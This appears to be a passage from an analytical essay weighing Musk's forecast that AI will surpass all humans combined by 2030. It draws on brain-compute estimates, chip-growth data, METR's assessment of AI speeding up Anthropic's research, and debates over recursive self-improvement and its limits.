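The strictest reading requires AI to beat the best person in every field, and AI plainly does not. People are still ahead in graphic design, research planning and, if Marcus is right, writing novels that deserve a Pulitzer Prize. Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not be enough, because the benchmark counts ties as successes and compares AI with working freelancers, not with the best in each trade. AI may not lead in every part of mathematics either, because a large part of a mathematician's work is explaining why something is true.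 After Claude settled another old problem, the Jacobian conjecture, in July, the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one could check that the answer was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

Musk's words mostly support the strict reading. In September 2025 he spoke of AI "smarter than any single human at anything", and at the end of August 2026 he still expected AI to take until the end of 2027 to become superhuman at everything digital. By that standard, the first half of the forecast will fail unless AI improves far more in the last weeks of December than it has in any month so far. The wording attributed to him in Dubai doesn't include "at anything", so it could also mean that AI would be broader than any one person, and in that sense he was probably right.

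## Whether AI could be smarter than all humans combined by 2030

Nobody can score the second half of the Dubai forecast yet. Its chances of coming true depend a lot on what Musk meant by "combined", which he has used in at least two senses.

### What "combined" could mean

In April 2024 Musk compared the "sentient compute" of AI with that of humanity. Compute is computing power, and he did not explain what would make it sentient. The natural reading is that he was comparing the total processing power of all AI chips with that of all human brains.

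A month later, at the Milken Institute's annual conference, Musk predicted that biological intelligence would eventually make up "less than 1 per cent" of all intelligence, Nordot reported, but he gave no date. This is a much stronger claim than AI overtaking humanity, which only requires the biological share to drop below half. To push that share down to 1 percent, AI would need 99 times as much intelligence as all people together.

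In Riyadh that October, Musk spoke of AI that can do anything all humans can do together, which is a claim about what AI can accomplish. People have to work together to run hospitals, build power stations and test new medicines. An AI could have more raw computing power than humanity and still be unable to do these things.

### Comparing computing power

The first sense makes it possible to calculate how long AI would take to catch up. Let N be the number of people, b the operations per second credited to one brain, C the computing power of all installed AI chips, and g the factor by which C grows each year. AI then catches up in log(N × b / C) / log(g) years, where N × b / C is the factor by which its computing power still has to grow.

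The world has about eight billion people (N), but nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match one brain (b). In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough. Estimates based on how neurons work ran from roughly 10^13 to 10^17, and Carlsmith put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent.

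Researchers usually count AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second and so roughly matches one brain on the middle estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at 15 million in January 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a total of about 40 million now. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* had earlier projected 100 million by December 2027. This fits, since another year of 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to 104 million.

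The growth rate is less certain than the total. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes an exceptional surge in 2023. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so 2.6 is probably closer to the current rate than 3.3. Musk's figure from the Moonshots podcast, tenfold a year, is much higher, though he was talking about AI in general, not only the number of chips.

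Under the middle estimate of b, AI's computing power has to grow 200-fold. At 2.6-fold growth a year, this takes about five and a half years, until mid-2032. The table gives the year of parity for each combination.

| Operations per second in one brain | 2.6-fold growth a year | 3.3-fold growth a year | Tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low) | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10^15 (middle) | 2032 | 2031 | 2029 |
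| 10^17 (high) | 2037 | 2035 | 2031 |

With the middle estimate, AI reaches parity by Musk's date only if computing power grows about 3.8-fold a year or faster. But b matters more than the growth rate. At 2.6-fold growth, making b a hundred times larger delays parity by almost five years, and using Carlsmith's extreme figure of 10^21 delays it until about the end of 2046.

Some reasonable changes to the method favour Musk's forecast. A chip runs all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time job takes up about 40. Counting only people's working hours puts the middle estimate for parity almost exactly at the end of 2030. Li also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power, because newer chips are better suited to the work. That rate would give parity in mid-2030, but using it means measuring chips by their useful output and brains by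 their raw operations.

The date would be later if "AI" in the forecast means one system, because the 40 million figure covers all AI chips in the world and no single AI runs on all of them. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, and thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers.

The bigger problem is that equal computing power would not mean equal ability. On the low estimate of b, AI already has half the processing power of humanity, but it clearly does far less than half of the world's thinking. Carlsmith assumed in his figures that someone had written the right software, and he warned that writing it could be very hard. Better software can also make up for a lack of chips, so the date when AI matches humanity's computing power is a poor guide to when it could do everything humanity does.

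### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

For AI to match humanity's results by 2030, progress would probably have to be much faster than in 2025. There is now good evidence that at least one company, Anthropic, has sped up. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of this acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

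The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster.

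Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of the overall pace of AI improvement implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that AI improves through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

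Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers get faster, their work must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and self-reports are weak evidence, but both suggest that AI is helping with much more than typing code.

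Two critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the main reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46 percent faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

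The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks the acceleration may have been a one-off. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and no one attributed that to AI assistance. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. The drop to 1.4 when METR includes other companies fits this explanation. This distinction matters for Musk's forecast because a company that is catching up does not make the frontier advance any faster.

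But the evidence since then favours a real acceleration, at least slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This was five points more than GPT-6 Astra and above the existing trend, although Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call it just one data point. METR staff also report that public models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

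### What a believer in 2030 expects

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many leading AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind that autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

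His main argument comes from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Sceptics reply that AI solves problems people have posed but has not come up with new fields or deep questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters much less in AI research, because an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method works, not why, and can find out by running a test. An AI that tries thousands of new combinations of known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress without deep insight.

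The argument is good for AI research, but most of what humanity does is harder to test. Patel partly accepts this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), where he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing so dramatic. He agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and says it is a mistake to think GPT-6 can automate all office work. His forecast depends on AI first automating AI research and then using the faster progress to fix such weaknesses.

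Patel's forecast is also for a weaker event than Musk's. An AI as good as the best expert in every field would be at or near Musk's first threshold, but not necessarily his second. The second could follow quickly, because a company can run as many copies of an AI as its chips allow, whereas a human expert takes decades to train. But Patel's date for the weaker event is 2030, so AI would have to reach Musk's second threshold almost immediately afterward to meet the 2030 deadline.

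### Reasons it could take longer

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come before that year as after. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the disagreement is mostly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data more efficiently. Each improvement speeds up the search for the next, until ten years of progress happen in perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50 percent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will take over AI research completely in 2027.

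Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. Someone who gives a 20 percent chance to an upheaval on this scale takes the possibility seriously. But Erdil's median is ten years after the end of Musk's window. Full automation is also a lower bar than being smarter than all humans combined, if it means only that AI could replace each worker.

Larger groups of researchers have given even later dates. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues, whose earlier survey prompted Musk's 2017 forecast, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their combined answer as a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the researchers were asked when every occupation would be automated, the 50 percent date was 2116. The two questions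 are nearly the same, so a gap of 69 years suggests that researchers are not very good at such forecasts. Their answers also predate the mathematical results of 2026, and the 50 percent date for tasks had already moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey. The survey is a reason to doubt anyone who is confident about 2030, but it is weak evidence that 2047 is the right date.

Electricity supply could limit AI even if the software is ready. The chips in the January total would draw over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. To match humanity on the middle estimate of b, AI would need eight billion H100 equivalents, which would draw about 5,300 gigawatts at the same efficiency. The United States uses 500 gigawatts on average, according to the figure Musk gave at Davos. Chips are becoming more efficient, but even after a tenfold improvement, AI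 would need slightly more power than the country uses now.

Musk told the Davos audience that electricity was the limiting factor for AI and that companies might soon make more chips than they could turn on, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. His solution is to put solar-powered data centres in orbit, which he said would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. For this, SpaceX needs its Starship rocket to be fully reusable, which he hoped to prove in 2026. Given how late his other projects have been, it would be unwise to count on orbital data centres before 2030.

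Money is another limit. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so Epoch AI thinks much faster growth in chip production would require dramatic changes to the economy. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) reports that demand for AI's output also seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company short of chips has to choose between serving its customers and doing more research.

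If "anything all humans can do together" includes physical work, 2030 looks far too early. At Davos, Musk said he expected Tesla to start selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. Even if the world had a million capable robots by then, which is a generous assumption, the number would have to grow twentyfold every year to reach eight billion, one per person, by the end of 2030. Fewer might be enough if each robot did the work of several people, but AI would still have to build the factories. Research on ageing or new drugs would also take time, however capable the software, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients.

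### Whether the gains will feed on themselves

Most of the disagreement about 2030 is over whether faster AI research leads to still faster AI research or runs into limits. Suppose AI first doubles the pace of research after 12 months. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 24 months. In practice something would stop the process, but AI could improve enormously first. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, almost five years in all, and later ones take longer still.

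Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. One possible bottleneck is that many new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips would benefit little from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against a runaway gain but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms' progress every few months, and the supply of chips changes too little in that time to explain much of the gain. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure this and asks them to publish the data.

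The companies could also choose to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each company commit not to exceed certain capability limits until it can better understand and monitor its AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is open to shared measures of this kind and writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If such limits delayed the second threshold beyond 2030, Musk's date would be wrong, though not necessarily because he misjudged the technology.

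By 2028 it should be much clearer which side is right. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates this to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. If each gain speeds up the next, progress should by then be at least four times as fast as before AI began to help, even at companies that haven't bought many more chips. AI should also have caught up with ordinary employees in open-ended work such as research planning, where it still does worse than they do.

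If there are bottlenecks, Claude may well lead nearly all of Anthropic's research by 2028 while the company's models improve only about twice as fast as in 2025. The companies that buy the most chips would then make the most progress. Erdil's predictions for the end of 2027 describe impressive but gradual gains, with AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If that is still roughly the state of the art in 2028, AI would have at most three years to become smarter than all humans combined.
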